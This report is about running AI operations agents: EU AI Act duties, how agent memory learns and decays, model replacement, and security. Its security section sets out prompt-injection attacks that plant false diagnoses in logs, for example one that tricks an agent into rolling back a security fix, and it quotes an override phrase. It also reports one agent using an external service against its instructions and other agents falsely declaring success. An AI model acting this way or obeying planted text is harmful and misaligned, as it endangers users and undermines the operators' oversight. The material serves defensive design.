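The EU's AI Act sets logging and human oversight duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, but those duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. For AI in products covered by Annex I, they apply from August 2, 2028. The regulation left the Act's main logging and oversight articles unchanged.

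The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the organization using the system. The article lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance guide, wrongly presents these fields as minimum requirements for logging in general.

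Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding the system's limits, overriding its output and stopping it safely. Oversight has to suit the system's risks and autonomy, but a person doesn't have to approve every action. Unattended operation could therefore be lawful, though an emergency stop might not be enough if nobody is available to press it.

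Article 26 requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless applicable law provides otherwise. EU data protection law still applies to any personal data in those logs.

Most operations agents probably fall outside these duties. In critical digital infrastructure, the Act covers only AI intended as a safety component. The European Union's amended definition covers components that are intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that rolls back an online shop's checkout is clearly outside this definition.

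A cloud company has to check more carefully whether its agent is high-risk. The European Commission's draft examples treat a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not systems that manage trouble tickets, optimize a network or predict its load. An agent that restarts virtual machines resembles the systems that are not high-risk. If it could also switch off a data centre's fire protection, it would be much closer to the fire alarm example.

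Acting without a person may also affect whether an agent is classified as high-risk. One example in the European Commission's draft is a system that warns an electricity control centre of likely outages. The draft places this system outside the high-risk category partly because it doesn't act on its own, an argument that wouldn't apply to an agent that switched the power itself.

These examples are only a guide. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) dates the draft to May 19, before the EU adopted the amended definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It is especially unclear how the definition would apply to an agent running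 a cloud platform that hospitals depend on, where an outage could indirectly endanger patients.

High-risk systems already in service before December 2, 2027 come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. A new model or a new power to make repairs might count as a significant change, so a company that regularly upgrades its agent shouldn't rely on this exemption.

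Companies also lack an official technical standard for these logs. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development.

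## Learning: memory, corrections and model updates

The shop's engineers may find in the records that the agent mistook a cache failure for a capacity shortage. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the agent will repeat the mistake unless someone changes its instructions, its memory or the model itself.

Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) note in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* that the same causes return over the years, sometimes with different symptoms, and cite Google's estimate that a good playbook makes repairs about three times as fast. But playbooks go out of date as production changes. Zhao and colleagues point out that a procedure that resolved one incident may become unsafe after a change to the architecture or storage. Microsoft's engineers maintain over 50,000 troubleshooting guides (Walia, 2026, *FixItFlow*), far too many to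 recheck by hand after every release.

An agent that updates its own memory can keep up better, but each update changes the agent. Suppose the shop tests its agent and lets it roll back checkout alone, and the agent then writes a new lesson to its memory. The agent is now slightly different from the one the shop tested, but it still has the same permission. Nobody approved the change, although a colleague would have had to review even a one-line edit to the checkout code.

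### Five ways an agent can change

| Kind of learning | What changes | Can engineers read it? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and corrections | Short texts the agent reads in later sessions | Yes | Delete the text and check what it influenced |
| Playbooks | Instructions for one kind of incident | Yes | Restore the earlier version |
| Graph of past incidents | Links between problems and actions | Yes, but there may be thousands | Restore an earlier copy |
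| Further training | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output | No | Return to the earlier weights |
| New model from the supplier | The whole model | No | Return to the old model, if the supplier still offers it |

Engineers can fix a playbook by correcting the wrong line, but they can't correct a trained model this way. They can only test how the updated model behaves and reject the whole update if it behaves worse than the current model.

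### The Kiro team's learning loop

Somarouthu describes a four-step loop: investigate, record, compile and evolve. The agent investigates an incident and records what it found. The system compiles closed tickets into an archive that later sessions search first. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent drafts a new playbook or a change to an existing one, and engineers review the draft. Engineers and a nightly job maintain the library of 107 playbooks much like code.

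In one investigation, the agent found that 96.5% of a model's errors came from two of the service's isolated units, called cells, so the model as a whole was not short of capacity. The agent drafted a check of each cell on the night of an incident, and the team's playbook for rate limits now includes it.

When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction once and gives it to every later session. The team has accumulated hundreds of corrections over thousands of runs.

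This part of the loop failed because the software that captured lessons saved whatever text was pending when a session ended. If something interrupted the session, that text could be a raw ticket comment, which the agent then treated as established advice in later sessions. In the shop, an engineer's guess such as "restarting checkout again, seems to help" could have become a standing instruction.

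The team now checks each entry against a fixed format before saving it, and a nightly job prunes the store. Somarouthu doesn't say how many comments got in or whether they led to any wrong diagnoses. A format check can't catch a lesson that is well written but wrong. The team also finds and fixes the document that misled the agent, so that the agent doesn't have to choose between a correction and the text it contradicts.

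### How far a wrong lesson spreads

Suppose the shop's agent has 100 stored lessons, 3 of them wrong, and each session reads 10 at random. The chance that a session reads none of the wrong ones is:

(97 × 96 × … × 88) / (100 × 99 × … × 91) ≈ 0.73

The agent therefore reads at least one wrong lesson in about 27% of sessions, or about 68 of 250 investigations a month. Collecting more lessons of the same quality hardly helps, because the figure is still about 26% with 30 wrong lessons in 1,000. To cut it to 5%, the shop could have only one wrong lesson in 200.

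Real systems don't usually choose lessons at random. If the agent retrieves lessons that resemble the current incident, a wrong lesson about the cache will appear in few sessions overall but in nearly every session that handles a cache failure. If every session receives every correction, as at Kiro, then every session also receives any wrong ones.

An agent may read a lesson from memory without acting on it. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) proposes scoring each memory entry when the agent uses it. The scores cover whether the entry was relevant, was supported by evidence and influenced the agent, and whether the resulting action helped or did harm. Without such scores, one successful repair could seem to confirm all ten lessons an agent had read when it used only one.

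When the agent acts on a wrong lesson, the error can carry over into later runs. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how a wrong record influences one run, the system stores that run, and the stored run influences the next. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) adds that deleting the original lesson may not be enough, because the agent can relearn the error from runs that the lesson influenced. The audit record should therefore list the lessons the agent read as well as the documents, so that engineers can find the affected runs and stop the agent from learning from them.

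### Storing lessons or storing history

Wang and colleagues propose storing only records of past runs. For each new task, their agent retrieves a few of these records, writes temporary guidance from them if that seems useful, and discards it afterwards. Across three benchmarks of household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, the agent succeeded 59.9% of the time. The rate was 49.0% for an agent that retrieved stored lessons and 53.5% for one that retrieved past runs without writing guidance.

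Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite in operations. After each repair, their agent writes a playbook and a detector, a small program that looks for signs of the fault and suggests the playbook. The researchers ran the same 200 simulated incidents with each of four kinds of memory, always using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Memory | Incidents diagnosed and repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 62.7% |
| Past incidents, retrieved by similarity | 59.4% |
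| Past incidents, chosen by the model | 31.8% |
| Playbooks and detectors | 65.4% |

In the worst version, the model read summaries of past incidents and selected those that seemed relevant. After selecting one, the agent tended to keep pursuing that incident's cause even when later evidence suggested a different one. Microsoft's agent made the same kind of mistake when it shut down a virtual machine because of a similar case in its memory.

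The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues' agent retrieved only about five past runs per task, while Li and colleagues' agent searched a history that grew with every incident. The more successful memory in each study also adapted old experience to the current case. One agent wrote guidance for its current task, and the other's playbooks first checked whether the fault was present.

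Memory made Li and colleagues' agent faster, but not clearly more accurate. On 30 incidents that repeated known kinds of fault, the median time to resolution fell from 584 seconds to 282, while the success rate was 60.0% with memory and 63.3% without, a difference of one incident. On 30 unfamiliar incidents, the detectors suggested irrelevant playbooks in nine, and the agent rejected them without losing accuracy. In the shop, shortening a $100-a-minute outage by five minutes saves about $500. That saving doesn't justify giving the agent more authority, because its actions are no more likely to be right.

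### SuperDRI's graph of past incidents

*SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes a system that Microsoft uses for incidents in its cloud databases. Language models turned the tickets from over 1,300 incidents into a graph of more than 10,000 nodes. Each node is a problem, an action or an area of the service. The links show which problem causes another, which action resolves a problem, and which action usually comes next. The system merges similar nodes, so repeated incidents can share one path.

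During an incident, the agent finds the part of the graph that resembles the problem and chooses actions from it, mostly database queries. If nothing there fits, it searches another part. Its query tool is read-only and uses the permissions of the engineer who started the session. Engineers can edit the graph, and the next run uses the edit, which is convenient but leaves no time to test the change on old incidents.

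In a test on 61 incidents that weren't used to build the graph, the agent "reached mitigation" in over 90%. *GraphMind* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account of the same approach, defines this as completing the investigation with a conclusive answer, so the result doesn't measure how often the service recovered.

*GraphMind* also compares the graph agent with one that retrieves summaries of past tickets. On 93 later incidents, 3.8% of the graph agent's conclusions were not supported by the evidence it had gathered, compared with 22.7% for the other agent. In live use, experts rated 62 conversations and found that 16 reached a definite root cause and 44 produced useful evidence. These results support using such a graph to help engineers investigate, but they provide little evidence about unattended repairs.

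The system can also learn from its own runs. Each run gets a quality score Q between 0 and 1. If Q is at least 0.8, the system adds Q/n to the weight of each of the run's n steps, which makes later investigations more likely to follow them. A three-step run that scores 0.9 adds 0.3 to each step's weight.

The score combines a language model's assessment of the run's usefulness, the evidence for its conclusion and, when available, an engineer's rating. It doesn't include whether the service recovered, so a persuasive but wrong diagnosis could strengthen the path that produced it. With the learned weights, unsupported conclusions fell from 10.5% to 7.8%, though the margins of error overlap. The design also lets old weights fade, but Zhu and colleagues switched this off for the test.

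### AOI's use of failed attempts

Most of these systems learn from successes, although failures show more directly where an agent needs help. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 37 benchmark tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. A second model, the Evolver, rewrote each failed command sequence into a corrected plan. A smaller agent then received that plan as a prompt when it tried the same task.

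The plans raised the smaller agent's average success rate from 24.9% to 29.7%. None of the three repair tasks succeeded, with or without a plan. Because each plan came from a failed attempt at the same task, the result is better evidence about retrying known failures than about handling new ones.

Yang and colleagues trained the models' weights only on successful runs, although their paper's title describes failed attempts as training signals. They trained the agent's diagnostic model on 23 tasks and tested it on 63 others. Overall success rose from 33.7% to 42.9%, and success at detecting a problem rose from 65.5% to 90.9%, but success at locating the faulty part fell from 22.7% to 18.2%.

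That drop is one task in 22 and could be chance, although the rate also fell on 13 of those tasks when the researchers ran each five times. If the shop looked only at the overall score, it would accept the update. An agent that detects more faults but locates fewer of them might restart more healthy services, so the shop should separately test each skill that a permitted repair depends on.

### What a lesson should pass before the agent reads it

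An engineer might correct the agent by typing "it's the cache, not capacity". The shop could turn that into the following lesson.

| Gate | Entry for the cache lesson |
|---|---|
| Fixed format | "If requests and errors rise together, check the cache before diagnosing a capacity shortage" |
| Source | An engineer's correction, with the incident number and cache metrics |
| Verified outcome | Payments met the SLO again after engineers restored the cache |
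| Scope | Diagnosis of checkout incidents; gives no permission to act |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or when the shop replaces the cache |
| Human review | Approved by an engineer who didn't write it |
| Replay | On 40 old incidents, corrects 3 diagnoses and makes none worse |

*MemGuard* (2026) applies some of these gates automatically. Its records have fixed fields for content, applicability, risk and supporting evidence, and the system rejects a proposed memory that cites no evidence. It can also keep an uncertain lesson as provisional.

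Zhao and colleagues, who ended their literature search in August 2026, found no memory system reported to have both reliable expiry and reliable checks on outcomes. Newer work has narrowed that gap.

*STAIR* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that responds to cyberattacks and checks the outcomes. Software runs the same tests before and after each action and labels the action effective, high-risk or ineffective. In one example, shutting down a web server stopped the attack but also made the service unavailable to its users, so the action counted as high-risk. The agent can't see the tests, which makes them harder to pass without solving the problem.

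Li and colleagues also separate the health checks from the agent that makes repairs. They tested a similar separation when their system deployed 11 applications. Without a separate judge, the agent declared success every time, but only four applications worked, compared with all 11 when the judge was used. An agent therefore shouldn't decide by itself which of its repairs are good enough to learn from.

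*Incident Memory* (Agrawal and Babu, 2026) handles expiry by reducing a note's score over time. The score halves every 7 days for notes on a single incident, every 90 days for team processes, every two years for patterns of behavior, and every five years for facts about the system's structure. The memory system also returns only the newest unexpired note of each kind on a topic. In a controlled test, it returned no outdated facts, while a wiki-style store returned outdated facts 36% of the time.

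A description's age is a poor guide to its accuracy when a system changes suddenly. A year-old description of the shop's database would keep 87% of its score even if the shop replaced the database yesterday and nobody recorded the change. Li and colleagues instead mark a playbook for review when a code change removes or renames something it mentions. They don't retire playbooks for lack of use, because one needed only once a year may cover a fault the agent couldn't work out alone.

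The shop can use both methods by giving each lesson an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it sooner. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) notes that the web's standard protocol lets a response include an expiry time and a way to check whether it is still current, while the suggestions that agents store have neither.

The agent also has to stop receiving memories once they expire. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) found that the memory system Graphiti marks revoked records but still returns them by default. Another system, mem0, is supposed to delete contradicted memories but kept them in the tests. The shop can check its own system by storing a harmless rule, revoking it and seeing whether the agent still receives it.

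None of the newer systems fully solves this problem. Jiang and colleagues kept their memory fixed during testing, so they didn't show how it would age. Agrawal and Babu build playbooks only from resolved incidents, but knowing that an incident was resolved doesn't show which step resolved it. Li and colleagues' agent can add its own playbooks without human approval once software confirms that the detector compiles and the playbook exists.

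Human review works only if there are few enough lessons to read. If the agent proposed a lesson after each of 250 investigations a month, and each lesson took ten minutes to review, engineers would spend about 42 hours a month on review and would probably develop approval fatigue. The shop could consider only lessons that come from a human correction or a surprising outcome, and release them in a weekly batch. Each batch would get one replay test and one version number for the audit record. An urgent fact, such as an outage at the payment company, can go into the notes for the current incident and expire when the incident closes.

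The replay should include incidents the lesson ought to help with and others it shouldn't affect. The cache lesson might correct the agent's diagnosis of cache failures but also lead it to blame the cache during a real surge of customers.

### When the supplier replaces the model

The agent earned its rollback permission with a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and memory. Replacing the model changes the most important part of that combination, and even a better model can fail in cases the old one handled.

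Suppose the shop replays 200 old incidents. The old model gets 190 right and the new one 194. The new model might have corrected all ten of the old model's mistakes and made six new ones. If those six are all rollbacks of releases that changed how the shop stores orders, the new model could lose orders that the old one would have protected. The engineers should therefore compare the models incident by incident.

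Instructions written for the old model can also become harmful. Rachleff and colleagues warn that teams may have to cut prompts and rework parts of a system that hinder newer models. Stored lessons can have the same effect. A strong warning against diagnosing capacity shortages may help a model that diagnoses them too often, but could make a better model overlook a real one. The shop should test the new model with and without the old lessons.

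During the tests, the old model can keep its permissions while the new one runs in shadow mode. Suspending automatic rollbacks for two weeks instead would cost about $5,000, assuming five bad releases a month and a 20-minute wait that costs $2,000 each time. If the supplier retires the old model before the tests are finished, the new one needs the same limits as an untested backup model.

Some changes are not announced. Zhao and colleagues recommend replaying representative failures after any update to the model, tools or stored knowledge, and note that an agent's tools can change while the model's name stays the same. The shop could also replay 50 old incidents every night. If the agent normally fails each one 4% of the time, seven or more failures in a night would happen by chance only about once a year. If the failure rate rose to 20%, the first night's test would produce at least seven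 failures about 90% of the time. When a test produces seven or more failures, the shop should immediately return the agent to shadow mode, then look for the cause.

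## Security: hostile text, tools and leaked secrets

Replaying old incidents shows the shop how its agent handles ordinary faults, but not how it behaves when someone tries to mislead it. An attacker can study the public website, choose when to attack and try again after a failure. During an attack, the agent's chance of being right may be far lower than p, the figure the shop measured in its tests.

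In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an agent reads, to steer what the agent does. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and this material as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them.

### How strangers reach the agent

Attackers can reach an operations agent more easily than an email assistant, for which they have to get a message into someone's inbox. The agent reads logs, and services routinely log what strangers send them. If a customer types something that checkout can't process, the error message often repeats it. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) points out that any user whose input causes an error can put text in the logs this way, without special access. Senders also choose other text that gets logged, including the web addresses they request, the usernames they try and the way their browser describes itself.

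Google's Detectr, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, looks for signs of outages in social media posts, support requests and product forums. It catches problems that ordinary monitoring misses, but anyone can write to those sources.

The attacker can also influence when the agent reads the text. A burst of failed requests sets off an alert, which starts an investigation. At 02:30, no engineer looks at the logs before the agent acts on them, and the agent has permission to change production.

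### A false clue in the checkout logs

Suppose version 42 of checkout fixes a security hole in version 41. To reopen the hole, an attacker sends checkout hundreds of requests that are bound to fail. In a field that the shop logs, each request includes a sentence that blames the errors on the new release and recommends the previous one. The errors set off the alert. The agent reads the logs, finds an explanation that fits the symptoms and rolls checkout back to version 41. The agent had permission for the rollback and an engineer can reverse it, but the attacker can use the hole until then.

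The planted sentence resembles evidence because it contains a wrong answer to the question the agent is already investigating, not an instruction to abandon the task. An engineer might wonder why a customer's name contains advice about releases.

Comparing failure rates between versions could expose the trick. If some servers still run version 41 and the shop divides requests at random, the attacker's requests will fail about equally often on both versions, whereas a bad release would fail more often on version 42. A gateway would also stop this attack if it paged an engineer before any rollback that removes a security fix.

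### The "AI Oops" experiments

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of attack. Their tool explored the public side of an application, sent requests meant to cause errors, and planted a false cause and a harmful repair. It had no information about the application's internals or the agent.

The attacks targeted three healthy test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. The planted repair was to install software from an untrusted source, return to a version with a known security hole, or weaken a security setting. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 in one of two designs. The attack succeeded in 90% of 180 trials, with five trials for each of the 36 combinations. Even the more robust design, running on GPT-4.1, chose the attacker's repair 82.2% of the time.

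Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten familiar injections, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. None worked, even in the setup that had been easiest to attack. In more than half of those runs, the agent recognized the text as malicious. An agent tested only with such phrases could get a perfect score and still be vulnerable to a false diagnosis.

Human approval might not have helped much, because the agents often added accurate details to the false explanation, such as the web server's exact version, which the attacker hadn't supplied. An engineer who checked those details would have found them correct.

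### Results on newer models

Models differ widely in how often they follow planted commands. In April 2026, Shah tested eight models on cloud logs and similar records containing such commands. Shah recorded the agents' commands but did not execute them. An agent's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B).

Recognizing an attack didn't always keep an agent safe. Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72% of trials but ran some other dangerous command in 19%, compared with none of 50 trials on harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 16% of attacked trials and 18% of harmless ones, so the attack may have had little effect on that rate.

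Current models resist injected instructions to do something unrelated to the user's task much better than instructions to do a plausible but wrong version of it. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of attack on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two sets of agent tasks that include banking, travel and shopping. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

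| Model | AgentDojo, unrelated goal | AgentDojo, plausible error | AgentDyn, unrelated goal | AgentDyn, plausible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 1.0% | 16.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 0.0% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 32.0% |

The models ran with little or no reasoning and no added defences, so a well-built agent might do better. The tasks weren't operations tasks either, but a false diagnosis in the shop's logs is much more like a plausible error than an unrelated goal.

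In the most recent test, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) had Gemini 4 decide which security alerts in a simulated company were harmless. Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of 28 attacks without any planted text. Fixed phrases telling it to dismiss an alert never worked, but an attacker that wrote plausible excuses, such as a claim that engineers had authorised the activity, got it to dismiss 17% of the rest.

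Some published attack rates are wrong because of scoring errors. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rescored one set of runs and found a true success rate of 1.2%, not the 21.7% given by a looser rule. The looser rule counted any use of the tool the attacker wanted as a success, even for something harmless. The paper also describes a fault that dropped 91% of the planted texts before the agent saw them, though each was still counted as an attack. When the shop tests its own agent, it should confirm that the agent read the planted text and then check exactly what the agent did.

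An attack can also do harm even when it fails to control the agent. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, attacks compromised only 8.4% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, but the model's success rate on the user's tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. In the shop, if an agent refuses a planted repair but never finds the real fault, customers still can't pay.

### Treating telemetry as data

The simplest defence is to label each log field and tell the model that the contents are untrusted. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, acting as a security analyst. The labels cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. Also limiting the model to a few fixed answers cut it to 11.8%.

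Summaries were the most vulnerable. Without defences, text that imitated both the end of a log and an official verdict corrupted 96% of them. Most of the corrupted summaries left the attack out or played it down, which is harder for a reader to notice than a claim that it was harmless. An engineer who takes over an incident often starts from the agent's summary, so the summary should link to the original log lines.

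Prompt-injection filters have missed most attacks hidden in telemetry. In the "AI Oops" experiments, commercial and open detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed every planted text, and a research detector caught 15%. Shah found that Microsoft's filter caught 1 of 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both recognized the same text outside a log. The surrounding timestamps and error codes apparently made the attacks look like ordinary operational advice.

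Removing outsiders' text altogether, as Pasquini and colleagues' defence AIOpsShield does, worked much better. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends a unique marker through every public input it can find, then searches the telemetry for the marker to identify which fields outsiders can write to. When the agent requests telemetry, the software replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one customer caused forty errors. Engineers can still read the original text.

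None of the attacks succeeded with AIOpsShield in place. The agent remained about as useful, completing 17 of 36 runs on ordinary faults, compared with 18 without the defence. But the fields that the defence covers were found with the same exploration tool that the attack used, so the test is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who finds a different way in. Engineers who know the code can add inputs that the tool missed.

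AIOpsShield can also miss text in logs without a regular structure, and it can hide the cause of a fault. If checkout crashes on names with an apostrophe, the agent will see only "User#12" and "User#31", and an engineer may have to find the pattern. AIOpsShield doesn't change the number of errors either, so an attacker can still create a false alarm by sending thousands of bad requests. The shop's agent should therefore compare the two versions of checkout before a rollback, even when the logs contain no hostile text.

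### Planted memories and changing tools

Planted text can outlast the incident if it gets into the agent's memory. A user with few permissions can leave a note that influences an administrator's later session, and an outsider might do the same without an account. If the shop's agent treats the false clue about version 42 as true, it may save a lesson that this kind of error should be fixed with a rollback, and clearing the logs won't remove that lesson.

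The checks that catch accidental errors in memory also help here. Replaying 40 old incidents can catch a lesson that spoils ordinary diagnoses, but it will miss one that an attacker wrote to apply only to a situation that hasn't occurred yet. The source of a lesson is a better guide, so the shop should reject any lesson supported only by text that an outsider could have written, however sensible it sounds.

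The model reads each tool's description to decide when to use the tool. Microsoft found that an MCP server can change after approval, so an attacker could also plant instructions in those descriptions. The shop's record of approved operations should therefore include them.

Checking the descriptions can't reveal a change in the code behind a tool. Shah cites an attack on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, in which someone inserted instructions to delete cloud resources into an extension for a popular code editor. If the shop runs its own copy of a tool, it can hold back updates until an engineer has reviewed them. It can't do that with a tool on a supplier's servers, so it should give such a tool as little data and authority as possible.

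### How secrets spread

Microsoft's agent saved a customer's credential to memory with a note never to use it. By then the model had already read the credential and could repeat it in anything it wrote. The secret also reached the sub-agents helping with the investigation. There was no attacker, but someone who could later steer any of those sessions might have obtained the credential.

The shop has to replace a leaked credential even if it deletes every copy, because it can't be sure who or what has already read them. Software that removes secrets before the model sees them can miss an unusual format or a password in a screenshot, so the shop should test it by putting a fake password in a log and then searching for that password in everything the agent writes.

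In another of Microsoft's incidents, an alert included a screenshot, and the agent had no tool for reading images. It sent the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the internet and used the reply. The agent had been instructed not to do this, but the network allowed it. The screenshot was a test image, but a real one could have exposed customers' data to a company that nobody at Microsoft had checked.

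### Isolation and outgoing traffic

Microsoft's agent runs code in a separate, small virtual machine. Microsoft chose virtual machines over containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers on one computer share the core of its operating system. A flaw in that core could let hostile code escape its container.

The virtual machine blocks outgoing traffic by default, so if the agent tries to send a screenshot to an unapproved website, the request will fail. Because this leaves the screenshot unread, the shop should provide an approved image reader or have the agent report that it couldn't read it.

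Data can still leave through approved routes. The shop's agent has to write tickets, and if customers can read some of them, a planted instruction could get it to paste private information there. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) demonstrated a similar attack, in which planted text led agents to pass data to a logging tool. It succeeded in 63% to 100% of attempts across 18 combinations of models and tool servers. Brokered credentials don't prevent this, because the agent is using a permitted tool. The shop can limit such leaks by keeping customers' data out of investigations that don't need it and by checking text before it goes anywhere public.

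### Rules the model can't change

None of Microsoft's four incidents involved an attacker. Microsoft argues that this matters little for the controls, since production receives the same command whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker planted it. For example, a gateway that blocks deletions will block them in either case.

Canale's simulation shows how much fixed rules can help. Its rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to human analysts and let Gemini 4 dismiss others only when it was highly confident. Of the 127 attacks that the system detected, 102 reached an analyst whatever the model concluded. An attacker with four rounds of feedback then tried to hide seven of the others and failed every time. With only seven attacks tested, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as about 35% by the earlier formula. On three new simulated companies, the model dismissed 4 of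 the 23 detected attacks that depended on its decision.

Fixed rules are weakest where the harmful action is also a normal repair. The shop can't forbid rollbacks without losing the agent's most useful action, but it can require evidence that outsiders can't easily fake, such as the comparison between versions, and have ordinary software collect it. An attacker then has to corrupt the measurement as well as mislead the model.

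### Will better models solve the problem?

The case for waiting for better models is stronger than it was a year ago. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. On a later test, which isn't directly comparable, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios.

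Zero successful attacks in 129 attempts would still be compatible with a success rate as high as about 2.3%. That limit assumes that future attacks resemble the ones tested, but attackers look for ones that don't. Opus 5 also followed plausible errors in 7.5% and 16.5% of cases in Gong and colleagues' tests. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Microsoft replies that better models will make mistakes rarer but won't reduce the damage when one happens. On the shop's earlier figures, if 2% of attacks succeed, an attempt to cause a mistaken $500 rollback costs $10 on average, while an attempt to destroy $500,000 of orders costs $10,000. A better model alone would have to cut the success rate to one in 50,000 to bring the second figure down to $10. The shop can achieve more today by taking away the agent's permission to delete orders.

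Better models still help, because permissions can't prevent a harmful action that the agent is allowed to take. A model that treats repair advice in a customer's name as suspicious could stop the rollback to version 41. That rollback might cost far more than $500 if it reopened a security hole.

The shop may give a better model more permissions, which could increase the risk from attacks. Microsoft expects smarter models to take more actions without review. If a new model cuts the success rate of attacks to a tenth but its new permissions let a successful attack do a hundred times as much damage, the expected loss from each attempted attack rises tenfold. Before adding a permission, the shop should have someone attack the agent in a test environment, targeting the new action and changing tactics after each failure.
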